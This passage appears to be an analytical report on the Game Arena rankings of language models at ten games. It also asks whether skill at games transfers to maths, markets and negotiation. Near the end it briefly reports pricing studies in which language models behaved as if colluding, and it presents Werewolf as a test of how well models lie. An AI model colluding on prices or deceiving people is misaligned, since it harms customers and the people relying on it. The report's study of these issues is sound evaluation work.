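3. Each game gets the same total weight. There were 28,326 episodes of Bargaining and only 8,838 of chess, so one Bargaining result counts about a third as much as one chess result.
4. A Bradley-Terry model fits a single rating to the results from all ten games.

### How the scheduler decides what to play

Playing every scheduled pair to its limit would have taken 384,200 episodes and cost about $3.8 million. The Game Arena spent $1.4 million by cutting short the pairings whose order was already clear. Every few minutes, a program refits the ratings for each game and calculates its confidence *q* that it has two models in the right order. This depends on the difference between their ratings divided by the standard error of that difference. When *q* is above 0.95, the program keeps only this fraction of the planned games:

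1 − ((*q* − 0.95) / 0.05)³

In chess, each pair is scheduled to play 20 games in each order. If the rating difference is twice its standard error, *q* is about 0.977 and the target falls only to 16. If it is three times the standard error, *q* is about 0.999 and the target is a single game. Pairs within 40 points of each other played 95.6% of their maximum number of games, and pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%.

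The deployed version mistakenly counted each episode of the two team games as four separate results, which overstated the certainty of the results and stopped some pairings too early. This had little effect on the total savings, because the other eight games saved nearly the same share of episodes, 61.9%.

The organisers tested the scheduler by replaying it 200 times on the results of an earlier chess tournament, in which each pair of the 18 models had played 40 games. The scheduler used an average of 1,462 of the 6,120 games and always found the same top five as the full tournament. Spreading the same number of games evenly found that top five only 54.5% of the time. But the scheduler reversed the top two models, which were 6.7 points apart in the full tournament, in 77.5% of the replays, so a narrow first place is poor evidence that one model is better than another.

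### Who leads, and in which games

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the overall ranking with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (356), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (313) and GPT-5.5 (284). GPT-6 Luna is last with 78. By the Elo formula, Carbon should score about 59% against Argon and 88% against Luna in a game chosen at random from the ten.

The same four models stay at the top of this list if any one game is left out, and under six of the seven methods the organisers tried for combining the games. Lower down, the exact order means little, since only 11 of the 38 neighbouring pairs differ by more than chance could easily explain.

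The order within individual games is very different. The table gives each model's rank among 39, or among 28 in poker:

| Model | Overall | Chess | Dots and Boxes | Bargaining | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 39 | 1 | Not tested |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 3 | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 26 | 7 | 30 | 6 |
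| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17 | 6 | 21 | 33 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 | 38 | 23 | 24 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33 | 25 | 38 | 29 | 7 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash is sixth at chess and last at poker. Among the 28 models that have played both games, it is fourth at chess. At poker it finished 187 points behind the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which is seventh at chess. That gap is far outside the margins of error, so bad luck doesn't explain it. But Gemini 3.7 Flash does well at both games, so Google's models aren't weak at poker in general.

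The three overall leaders have no poker results because the organisers last updated the poker data on 8 October, so their overall ratings come from nine games. GPT-6 Astra, which is fourth overall, has played all ten and ranks first at poker. Nobody knows whether the other three would stay ahead of it if they played poker too.

Carbon's result in Dots and Boxes is the strangest. In this game, players take turns drawing lines between dots, and whoever completes a box scores it and moves again. Carbon ranks first in six of the nine games it played and second in two others, but last in this one, where Claude Fable 5.2 should score more than 99% against it. Experts rated Dots and Boxes as requiring much the same skills as chess, so a lack of these skills probably doesn't explain the result. Carbon also used an average of 46,326 tokens, or fragments of words, per turn, more than twice as many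 as any other model in this game. It may have lost some games by reaching a limit rather than by choosing bad moves, but the paper doesn't explain the result.

### What the ratings depend on

Google has an interest in these results because it owns Kaggle and made the top two models. Everyone who wrote *Schedule, Rank, Profile* works for Google DeepMind or Kaggle. They chose the games, the harness and the method of combining results, and each choice could favour some models, even unintentionally. The ranking is still worth taking seriously, because Google has published the code for the games and harnesses, and an independent website, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, also puts Google's models first at chess. The website does not cover the other nine games.

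All 39 models in the 2026 ranking come from four American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so the top model is first only among those companies' models. The 2025 exhibition included two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, but the 2026 ranking has none.

A model's rating can change between releases of a ranking even if the model itself stays the same. GPT-5.5 fell from 311 points in the first release, which ranked 23 models, to 284 in the release that ranked 39. The organisers kept the average rating of 15 unchanged models fixed so that new entrants wouldn't shift the whole scale, which means GPT-5.5 lost ground relative to the other 14. But only two of the 105 pairs among these 15 models swapped places.

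The choice of opponents has a larger effect. One overall rating can't match a model's strength in every game, so the rating depends partly on how often the model plays close rivals rather than much weaker models. The organisers simulated removing each model and re-entering it under an idealised version of the scheduler, which favours games between close rivals. The top three models ended up 61 to 71 points below their actual ratings. Their order might well stay the same because they fell by similar amounts, but the drops are about as large as Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon. The margin of error on Carbon's rating, about 8 points either way, doesn't include this effect.

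### How well language models play chess by human standards

Several tests compare models with people or with programs of known strength. They include different models, and some results are out of date.

*ChessArena* (Liu, 2026) evaluated 13 models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program trained to imitate amateur players rated around 1,100, and some lost to a player that moved at random. The paper appeared in July 2026, but Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Maia 1100* dates the results to September 2025 and lists models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, so the results are evidence about an earlier generation of models. Liu also found that extra chess training brought Qwen3-8B, a small model, close to much larger reasoning models, which suggests that lack of practice explains part of the weakness.

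These results are hard to reconcile with the rating of 1,686 that the Game Arena's organisers estimated for o3 at about the same time. A player at that level should score about 97% against one rated 1,100. Maia-1100 may play above 1,100, because it chooses the most common amateur move and so leaves out many individual blunders. The two tests may also have presented the game differently. Either way, neither number reliably measures how o3 would do against people.

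Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) compares models with people on single moves. Epoch, a research group, wanted positions that no model could have memorised, so it generated 100 new ones:

1. A program plays the first six moves of each side at random.
2. The chess engine Stockfish plays the rest of the game at a randomly chosen strength.
3. Full-strength Stockfish looks for positions in which there was only one best move and the weaker version missed it.
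4. The program removes positions where the best move is an obvious capture.

In December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Five human players, rated from 1,700 to 2,400, each tried 20 of them and scored between 40% and 75%. A player rated 2,265 solved 50% and one rated 1,700 solved 47%, so these scores are a poor guide to a player's rating. With only 20 puzzles each, luck could easily move a score by 10 percentage points. Their puzzles were also slightly harder than average, since models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on them than on the full set.

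Solving a puzzle is easier than winning a game, partly because the solver knows there is a single best move to find. A player in a game has to recognize the critical moment without being told, then follow up correctly for dozens of moves. A model with a high puzzle score might therefore still fail to win from the same positions.

The most recent estimate on a rating scale used for human players comes from the independent website, which had models play chess engines with known ratings on Lichess, a chess server. The website rates Gemini 4 Carbon, on its medium reasoning setting, at 2,243 on the Lichess scale. It converts this to about 2,132 on the International Chess Federation (FIDE) scale, the level of a strong club player. Such a player should score about 11% of the points against someone rated 2,500, the rating required for the grandmaster title.

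Carbon played only 13 games for this estimate, winning seven, losing five and drawing one. The 95% interval runs from 2,038 to 2,449 on the Lichess scale. The website rates Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, only 65 points lower, while the two are 333 points apart in the Game Arena, which has a far larger sample. So the website has too few games to show how much the models have improved. The estimate could also be too high because engines don't look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly, as people might.

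The Game Arena's ratings give another rough estimate. In November 2026, o3 was 17th at chess, 717 points behind Carbon. Adding that gap to the 1,686 estimated for o3 in 2025 would put Carbon at about 2,400. But this assumes that the gap would be the same size against people, and the 1,686 estimate is itself doubtful.

| Test | Models date from | Opponent or comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
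| Chessdom's report on the Game Arena | 2025 | Other models, converted to a human scale | o3 at 1,686 |
| Liu | 2025 or earlier | Maia-1100 | No model won |
| Epoch AI | Up to December 2025 | Five human players | Best model below 40%, people 40 to 75% |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | November 2026 | Rated engines | Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2,132 on the FIDE scale |

The best models in late 2026 therefore probably play chess better than most club players and worse than grandmasters. They remain far behind specialised engines, which need an estimated rating of at least 3,000 to enter the main engine championship.

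### Social games between models

*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf in February 2026. In Werewolf, villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them through discussion and votes. Models play both roles, so the game tests how well they lie and detect lies. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places. Kelly credits them with noticing when players' public claims didn't match their votes and using this to persuade teammates.

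Kelly presents Werewolf as a test of the "soft skills" that assistants will need at work, and as a safe way to study deception. But the published ranking has only one rating per model. A model could earn a high rating mainly by deceiving others or mainly by detecting deception, and the difference matters a lot to someone deciding whether to trust it. Separate win rates for villagers and werewolves would be more informative.

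Werewolf isn't one of the ten games in the November ranking. All ten have two players or two teams, so none of them tests whether a model can form an alliance, as Diplomacy does. Bargaining comes closest to negotiation, but the ranking records each episode only as a win, a draw or a loss. If the player with the higher payoff counts as the winner, a good negotiator can lose. These are invented payoffs for three possible outcomes:

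| Outcome | Model's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deal that is good for both | 9 | 10 | Loss |
| A worse deal for both | 5 | 4 | Win |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | Draw |

The first deal is the best of the three for the model but gives it the worst result in the ranking. Refusing to agree would have earned it a draw. A model that tries to get the best deal for itself will sometimes rank below one that plays only to finish ahead. The ranking turns a mixed-motive game into a zero-sum one, and average payoffs would be a better measure of negotiating skill.

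TextArena, a platform on which models play text-based games, hosted a contest on social skills with four games in which it isn't obvious what excellent play would look like. In IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?*, Leon Guertler, one of the people behind the platform, points out that AI has become superhuman at chess but never at negotiation, and adds, "We don't even know what that would look like." Negotiation has no equivalent of the chess engines that can grade every move, so tournaments between models can show which model does better but not how good the winner is.

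### What a final rating leaves out

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar ratings but different strengths. In their games of checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action against each other, Opus won 54, drew one and lost 13. Sol won 118 of their 200 poker matches, and in Bargaining it won eight, lost two and drew 12.

The expert ratings suggest that Opus is better at planning and Sol at reasoning about other players, but the difference may partly reflect how much each model reasoned in each game. Opus used between 1.7 and 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol in the four board games, while Sol used more than twice as many as Opus in poker and Bargaining. In all six games, the model that reasoned longer did better. The models might compare differently with equal limits on reasoning.

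Longer reasoning doesn't always help. Opus used three times as many tokens as Sol in Coin Game, but each won seven games and they drew the other 26. Across models, the link between token use and results is also weak. Grok 4.7 used nearly twice as many tokens per chess move as Carbon but ranked 19th. The independent website rates Carbon at 2,150, 2,243 and 2,101 on its low, medium and high reasoning settings, but the margins of error are too wide to tell whether the settings differ in strength.

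Records of play can show how a model wins or loses, which a rating alone does not. In 2,000 hands of poker, Opus bet or raised in 49.6% of its actions and Sol in 29.4%. Sol usually checked or called. Since Sol won more matches, Opus may have been too aggressive, which its developers could investigate.

*LLM Chess* separates failures to follow the rules from bad chess by reporting both how often a model wins and how much of the maximum game length it completes without breaking the rules. Two models might have similar win rates for different reasons. One follows the rules to the end of every game but chooses weak moves, while the other plays well until it attempts an illegal move. Measures of progress during the game, such as the value of the remaining pieces, can also separate weak models that all fail to win. They are less useful for strong players, who often give up a piece for a better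 position.

The Game Arena's own skill profiles are less helpful for finding weaknesses, because they can hide a model's failure in a single game. They multiply a model's results in each game by the experts' ratings of what the game requires, then average across the games. Carbon reaches the top of the scale for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, even though it came last in Dots and Boxes, which requires all three.

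For someone paying for thousands of decisions, a cheaper model in second or sixth place could easily be the better choice. GPT-6.1 Sol was five points behind GPT-5.5 but cost 2.4 cents per turn instead of 24.8. Carbon cost 27.7 cents, and Argon, 63 points behind, cost 7.2. The organisers adjusted these costs so that expensive games wouldn't dominate.

### Harnesses, illegal moves and token limits

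In late September 2026, the Game Arena moved eight older models to a new harness. Their overall ratings rose by 21 to 101 points, while those of the 15 unchanged models shifted by between −27 and +19. The average gain was 66 points, slightly more than Carbon's lead over second place. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, and its 101 points would raise its expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 64%.

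Five of the eight were Claude models, and they gained an average of 82 points. Before the change, Anthropic's older models looked much weaker in the ranking than they do now. This is the best evidence in the paper that a harness can affect a comparison between companies. It also means that we can't use ratings from different dates to measure how much models have improved unless the harness stayed the same.

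Illegal moves are less of a problem for the best models than they were in 2025, but they still occur. On the independent website, 99.8% of Carbon's moves were legal. At that rate, Carbon has about an 8% chance of attempting at least one illegal move in a 40-move game. It could therefore forfeit one game in twelve under a harness that disqualifies a player for the first illegal move, but would lose almost none if allowed a second try. Either rule is reasonable, depending on whether the test is meant to measure reliability or choice of moves.

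A limit on the length of an answer can have a similar effect. In October 2026, the auditing organisation Generality Labs reviewed Epoch's chess puzzles and found that several versions of Claude often used up their token budgets without submitting a move, which the benchmark had counted as a wrong answer. Epoch changed the harness so that it asks a model to continue after an interruption and, if the budget runs out, to give its best move immediately. Scores stayed broadly similar overall, but earlier scores could still have been misleading for the models that ran out most often.

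### Memorised chess and lucky poker

Familiarity with chess may still affect the Game Arena's chess ranking, even though memorised first moves don't decide it. The experts gave chess and checkers very similar ratings for every skill, but some models are much better at one than the other. Claude Opus 5 ranks sixth at checkers and 26th at chess. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, it won all four checkers games and lost all eight chess games.

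Google's models take six of the first seven places at chess but only two of the first seven at checkers. One plausible explanation is that the companies' training data contained different amounts of chess, which has far more published games and analysis than checkers. The paper doesn't test this. If it is right, a high chess rating partly measures how much chess a model has learned, and checkers or Lines of Action would better test planning in an unfamiliar position.

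Luck is the main difficulty in ranking models at poker. GPT-6 Astra, the top model, is expected to win only about 65% of its 100-hand matches against a mid-ranked model, while Carbon is expected to score about 99% against a mid-ranked model at chess. The Game Arena therefore needed an average of 79 poker matches per pair of models, compared with 12 chess games. Each poker match cost about $35.

In poker, the same cards are dealt twice with the seats swapped, but taking these pairs into account narrows the margins of error by only about 10%. Two models can play the same cards very differently, so the swap doesn't cancel all the luck. The ranking also gives a model that wins a match by one chip the same credit as one that wins every chip. Counting chips would use more of the information in each match, although a few very large pots could then dominate the result.

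The final problem is that every opponent in the Game Arena is another language model. A model can lead the poker ranking by exploiting other models' mistakes and still lose to a competent professional. Matches between the models wouldn't reveal this, just as matches between programs didn't in the 2016 poker competition. A few matches against specialised programs, which already exist for chess, checkers and poker, would put the whole ranking on a more meaningful scale.

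## Whether skill at games carries over to other tasks

A place in the Game Arena matters to most people only if it predicts something outside the games. Google presents such results as a signal of general problem-solving ability, and Kelly argues that mastering diverse games demonstrates proficiency across distinct cognitive skills. Statements like these can mean three different things:

- An agent that is good at a game is also good at other tasks.
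- A method that worked in games also works elsewhere.
- Training on games improves a model's reasoning in general.

Whether a trained program can do other tasks and whether the method behind it can be used for them are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. A copy of AlphaZero trained on chess can't play Go, let alone do mathematics, but researchers have used its method to find new algorithms and prove theorems.

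### Skill at a game and the ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the software engineer François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise it with built-in knowledge or more practice. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after a hundred games and the other after forty million. The first is clearly the better learner, but the rating doesn't measure that. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the ones it practised. In his own test, ARC, the system sees a few examples of a visual puzzle and must apply the same rule to a new case.

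According to a 2022 VentureBeat article, OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota 2 every day for weeks, yet players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, said in the same article that people wrongly assume that what is hard for humans is hard for computers. It is somewhat reasonable to assume that what is hard for one person is hard for another, since people all have to learn a game like chess in limited time with similar brains. That reasoning doesn't apply to a program that can play millions of games.

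Chollet's argument is weaker against language models, because a model that reads the rules of an unfamiliar game and plays it sensibly shows something close to the ability he wanted to measure.

Ensmenger, who wrote a history of chess as AI's fruit fly, worried about the research as well as the programs, because an experimental organism shapes the science that people do with it. Fruit flies suited the study of inheritance better than many other questions in biology, so geneticists who relied on them studied inheritance. Computer chess tournaments rewarded deep search, so programmers concentrated on it, and their programs became champions without explaining much about human thought. McCarthy complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

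*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticised general claims based on any fixed benchmark. Its main examples were ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Each contains whatever its makers chose to collect, but researchers often treated progress on it as progress in vision or language understanding as a whole. The same objection applies to a set of games, which doesn't measure general strategic ability just because it includes many games.

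### The case for varied games

The best reply to these objections is to test models on many different games, including some that nobody could have prepared for. A specialised chess engine would fail such a test, and a model that did well throughout would need some ability that is useful in all of the games. This answers much of Chollet's objection but only part of Raji and colleagues', because somebody still has to choose the games, and model rankings in the Game Arena vary greatly between games.

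The choice of games in a test suite matters as much as their number. Noam Brown, who helped build Libratus and Pluribus, told VentureBeat that programs have beaten people at the shooting game Counter-Strike since the 1990s, because fast reflexes and accurate aim are a large advantage. We would learn little about strategy from adding more games like that.

*AI GameStore* (2026) tested models on 100 games made for people. GPT-5.2 did best, averaging about 8% of the median human score. The average is geometric, so very low scores pull it down sharply. A model that matched the median person in half the games and scored 1% of the median in the other half would average 10%. Llama 4 Maverick, a much weaker model on most other tests, averaged about 6%, and the two models' margins of error overlap. So doing well on other tests was a poor guide to doing well in these games, at least for models from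 2025.

### Why correlations between tests are hard to interpret

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) compared eight models' results in video games with their results on 20 other benchmarks. Models that did well at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, also tended to do well at mathematics and programming. Results in Ace Attorney, a courtroom game about finding contradictions in testimony, were most closely related to results on a language test. A formula that combined scores in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding had a correlation of 0.93 with the Sokoban ranking, but only 0.25 with the ranking for the number puzzle 2048.

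Eight models are too few for this analysis. The formula has five weights and a constant to adjust, so an unrestricted version could typically reach a correlation above 0.8 even with random rankings. The published weights are all zero or positive, which makes a chance fit less likely, but a correlation of 0.93 is still weak evidence. Comparing individual games with individual benchmarks also involved 100 pairs, and about five of those would pass a conventional significance test by chance.

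Memorisation can produce a correlation too. In Ace Attorney, models scored higher the more closely their answers resembled transcripts published by fans. After the researchers disguised the names and reworded the text, this correlation disappeared, and the models' ranking instead matched the judged quality of their reasoning.

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* fits skill profiles to about 38,000 matches on the platform from *TextArena* (2025), then uses them to predict how well models solve mathematical problems. Such a prediction could be useful to someone who has only game results, but it doesn't show that games and mathematics require the same skill.

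A larger, newer language model with better training tends to do better at almost everything, so scores on any two tests are likely to correlate across a pool that contains both strong and weak models. In the same way, shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

Suppose that game scores and mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.72, and that each has a correlation of 0.85 with the models' general quality. The partial correlation estimates what would remain among models of equal quality:

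(r(games, maths) − r(games, quality) × r(maths, quality)) / √((1 − r(games, quality)²) × (1 − r(maths, quality)²))

The numerator is 0.72 − 0.85 × 0.85, which is almost 0, so general quality could explain the entire correlation. To find a shared strategic skill, researchers need to show that models that are better at one game than their general quality predicts are also better than predicted at other strategic tasks.

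### What unfamiliar games have shown

Researchers tried to reward general ability long before language models could read the rules of a game. In Stanford University's general game playing competition, which began in 2005, programs received a game's rules in a formal language shortly before they played it. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008. It simulated many games from the current position and favoured the moves that led to good results.

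CadiaPlayer showed that one method could play a wide range of games without human advice about any of them. But specialised programs remained stronger at well-studied games, and CadiaPlayer could play only games described in its formal language, because it needed exact rules to simulate every move.

*GENSTRAT* gives language models a similar test, using generated card games with rulebooks in English. In its main tournament, twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 games. For 27 of the games, the researchers could also calculate an equilibrium strategy. The five leading models they tested broke even against it, while the three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. This is strong evidence that the leading models can work out good play from unfamiliar rules.

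GPT-6 Astra made a move with no expected loss against equilibrium play in 99% of the decisions the researchers could score. But where equilibrium play mixes several actions, it usually chose the same one every time instead of randomising. In these small games, an opponent could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal by exploiting this.

The researchers then tested whether the ranking held in games further and further from the original 50:

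| New games | Rank correlation with the 50-game ranking |
|---|---|
| Ten new betting games from the same generator | 0.96 |
| Ten card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation, combined | 0.95 |

The researchers recorded their predictions for the ten new betting games before any match. In the last row, the correlations for the six individual games ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, which suggests that a single game is a much less reliable guide than several together.

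*GENSTRAT* also checked whether general quality explained the agreement. It measured quality with LMArena, a leaderboard based on which chatbot's answers people prefer. LMArena correlated at 0.75 with the 50-game ranking and 0.72 with the six different games. Putting these and the 0.95 into the formula above gives a partial correlation of about 0.9. With only ten models, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00, but it excludes zero, so people's preferences among chatbots don't fully explain the agreement.

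That is the best evidence so far for an ability that carries over between games, though it is less clear that the ability is strategic. Better general reasoning would help in all of these games, and LMArena measures reasoning imperfectly because people may prefer a chatbot for its style. Reading could matter too, since the 50 rulebooks run from about 8,600 to almost 39,000 characters, and accounting for their length removed more than half of Llama 3.3 70B's extra weakness in large games. A stricter test would compare models that do equally well on hard reasoning problems outside games.

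Even within this family of games, how well a model did depended on the particular game as well as on its overall strength. Variation specific to particular games was about a third as large as variation in the models' overall strength. Without Llama, which was far behind the others, the ratio was about two thirds, although that estimate is very uncertain.

### From AlphaZero to algorithms and proofs

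Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told VentureBeat in 2018 that games were "a very convenient proving ground" for algorithms meant for the real world. His claim is about methods, so it can hold even if a chess program is good only at chess. DeepMind's AlphaTensor and AlphaProof are two of the clearest tests of this claim.

AlphaTensor, which Fawzi, Balog and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, or grids of numbers. The standard method needs eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices. Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven in 1969, and using his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 instead of 64. AlphaTensor treats the search for such shortcuts as a game for one player:

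1. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication problem.
2. Each move subtracts a simple array built from three lists of numbers. This corresponds to one multiplication in the finished algorithm.
3. The player wins by reducing every number on the board to zero, and loses a point for each move.

AlphaTensor searches for ways to multiply matrices by playing a game in which a sequence of moves that clears the board is a correct algorithm, and a shorter sequence is a faster one. Like AlphaZero, it uses a neural network to guide its search. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer beat another of its records with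 a different method, so AlphaZero's approach worked on this problem but wasn't the only one that could.

AlphaProof applies a similar method to mathematical proofs. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is a step in the proof, and a program called Lean checks whether each step is valid. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, giving DeepMind's systems 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean's language, and some solutions took days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2025, language models reached gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary language, so this kind of formal search wasn't essential either.

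Both tasks share the features of games that AlphaZero relies on. A program can tell which moves are allowed, try millions of them with little computation, and verify whether it has succeeded. Even so, the researchers had to adapt the method considerably. AlphaTensor was trained on artificial problems with known answers, and AlphaProof needed a language model and millions of formal problems. Nobody could use the same procedure to search for a good foreign policy, because no program can check whether a policy has worked.

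Some methods from games have also helped in physical settings. Go-Explore, which learned difficult Atari games by returning to promising situations and exploring from there, improved the training of a robotic arm. Attempts with a robot are slower and riskier than attempts in a video game, but it is still easy to check whether the arm has completed its task.

### Training language models on games

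If games exercise general reasoning, playing them might improve it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game. The training included no mathematics or science problems. They then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and compared them with models that had learned to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table shows average scores as percentages:

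| Starting model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have not had the usual training to follow instructions or solve problems. They gained 8 to 10.5 percentage points, while the two models that already had this training gained 2.0 and 1.4. Self-play probably helped the base models more because it mostly taught them to use abilities they already had, for example by reasoning step by step and giving an answer in the right form.

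The researchers' game results support this explanation. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged an 18.7% win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games. At tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, it won less often than a player making random moves. After self-play on all three training games, its average rose to 59.5%, but an instruction-trained model without this training averaged 57.6%.

Liu and colleagues argue that it matters that opponents improve during training. Training against random players failed, and training against a fixed model produced smaller gains, so the format of the answers is unlikely to explain all of the gains. They also used GPT-4.1 to look for habits of reasoning that appear in both games and mathematics. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of game records and 71% of mathematics solutions. But working through cases is common in mathematics, so this doesn't show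 that the models learned it from poker. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4%, almost as high as training on all three games, so adding the other two helped little.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, made a fairer comparison by asking whether games are better training than the alternatives. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B in the same way on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems, then gave them 3,100 reasoning problems of other kinds:

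| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Training on games clearly improved performance on the reasoning problems, but only by 1.2 percentage points more than training on mathematics did. The margin of error (0.4 to 2.0 points) accounts for chance in the choice of problems but not in training, which could easily matter with only one trained model of each kind. The reasoning problems also included games. Results on separate tests of competition mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive.

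Narrower training had more uneven effects. *lmgame-Bench* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on small versions of Sokoban or Tetris. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Stacking blocks, two-dimensional version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
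| Online shopping | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

After training on Sokoban, the model improved at stacking blocks only when the task was spatial. This suggests that it may have learned to read grids more than to plan, since better planning should have helped in both versions. The gain in online shopping is harder to explain this way. It may come from practice at taking actions in sequence, which mathematics and database problems don't normally require.

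*Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tries to teach a model directly to reason about its opponents. Before each move, the model writes down what the opponent was trying to do, what the opponent expects the model to do, what the model itself intends, and how the opponent will respond. Training rewards the model for good results and for predictions that match the opponent's actual reasoning and moves.

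This training helped Qwen3-4B in the games it practised and in similar but larger ones. Training on Kuhn poker raised its Leduc poker score from 61 to 70 out of 100 when it moved first, and from 56 to 67 when it moved second. Training on tic-tac-toe helped with Connect Four, and training on a tiny version of Hanabi helped with a larger one. These results show transfer only between similar games.

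SPIRAL's model had trained on Kuhn poker and improved at mathematics, but in the same tests it scored 56 in both positions at Leduc poker, no better than the ordinary Qwen3-4B. The comparison may be unfair to SPIRAL, since Liu and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen3-4B. Still, a model that improves at mathematics after training on one poker game won't necessarily be better at another.

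*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limit in social reasoning. Training small models to work out what other people believe improved their performance on familiar kinds of problem, but the improvement disappeared when the problems' structure changed. A player may also learn the habits of a particular training opponent, so a good test should change both the game and the other players.

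### Markets, negotiations and real consequences

Two of *GENSTRAT*'s six additional games provide the most direct comparison between game scores and economic behaviour. One is a market in which two sellers compete over several rounds, pay to redesign their products, and don't know when the game will end. The other is a negotiation in which two models agree on a contract with four terms, without knowing how much the other values each term. The ranking from the 50 betting games correlated at 0.78 with results in the market and 0.82 with results in the negotiation.

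In the negotiation, stronger players earned more for themselves. Playing strength was less closely correlated with how much value the two sides created together (0.54), and with only ten models, that correlation could be due to chance. The ranking may be more useful to someone who wants a tough bargainer than to someone who wants agreements that benefit everyone. Weaker models were responsible for all but one of the cases in which a party made the basic mistake of accepting a deal worse than walking away.

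The samples were small, with an average of only about six pairs of matches per model in the market. Both settings were also simulations with complete rulebooks and exact payoffs. Real markets and negotiations add several difficulties:

- Goals are often unclear or conflict. A shop should make money, but it also has to keep its customers and obey the law. *GENSTRAT* cites pricing studies in which language models behaved as if they were colluding. Its own market ranks models by the difference between the two sellers' payoffs, so it wouldn't penalise two models that both kept prices high.
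- Rules change. A supplier may alter its terms or a government may introduce a tax halfway through a contract, and nobody provides a new rulebook.
- The participants may be unknown. A buyer can lie about who they are, bring in a partner or look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly, as the attackers did with KataGo.
- Mistakes can be very costly. Suppose an agent earns $10 on 999 deals and loses $5,000 on the next. It averages about $5 a deal, better than an agent that always earns $4, but a small business might not survive the loss.

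Anthropic encountered some of these problems in 2025, when it let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. Employees talked the model into giving discounts, and it sold some items for less than it had paid. It could have calculated the profit on any of those sales, but it lacked the judgement to refuse a friendly customer, which a poker score doesn't measure.
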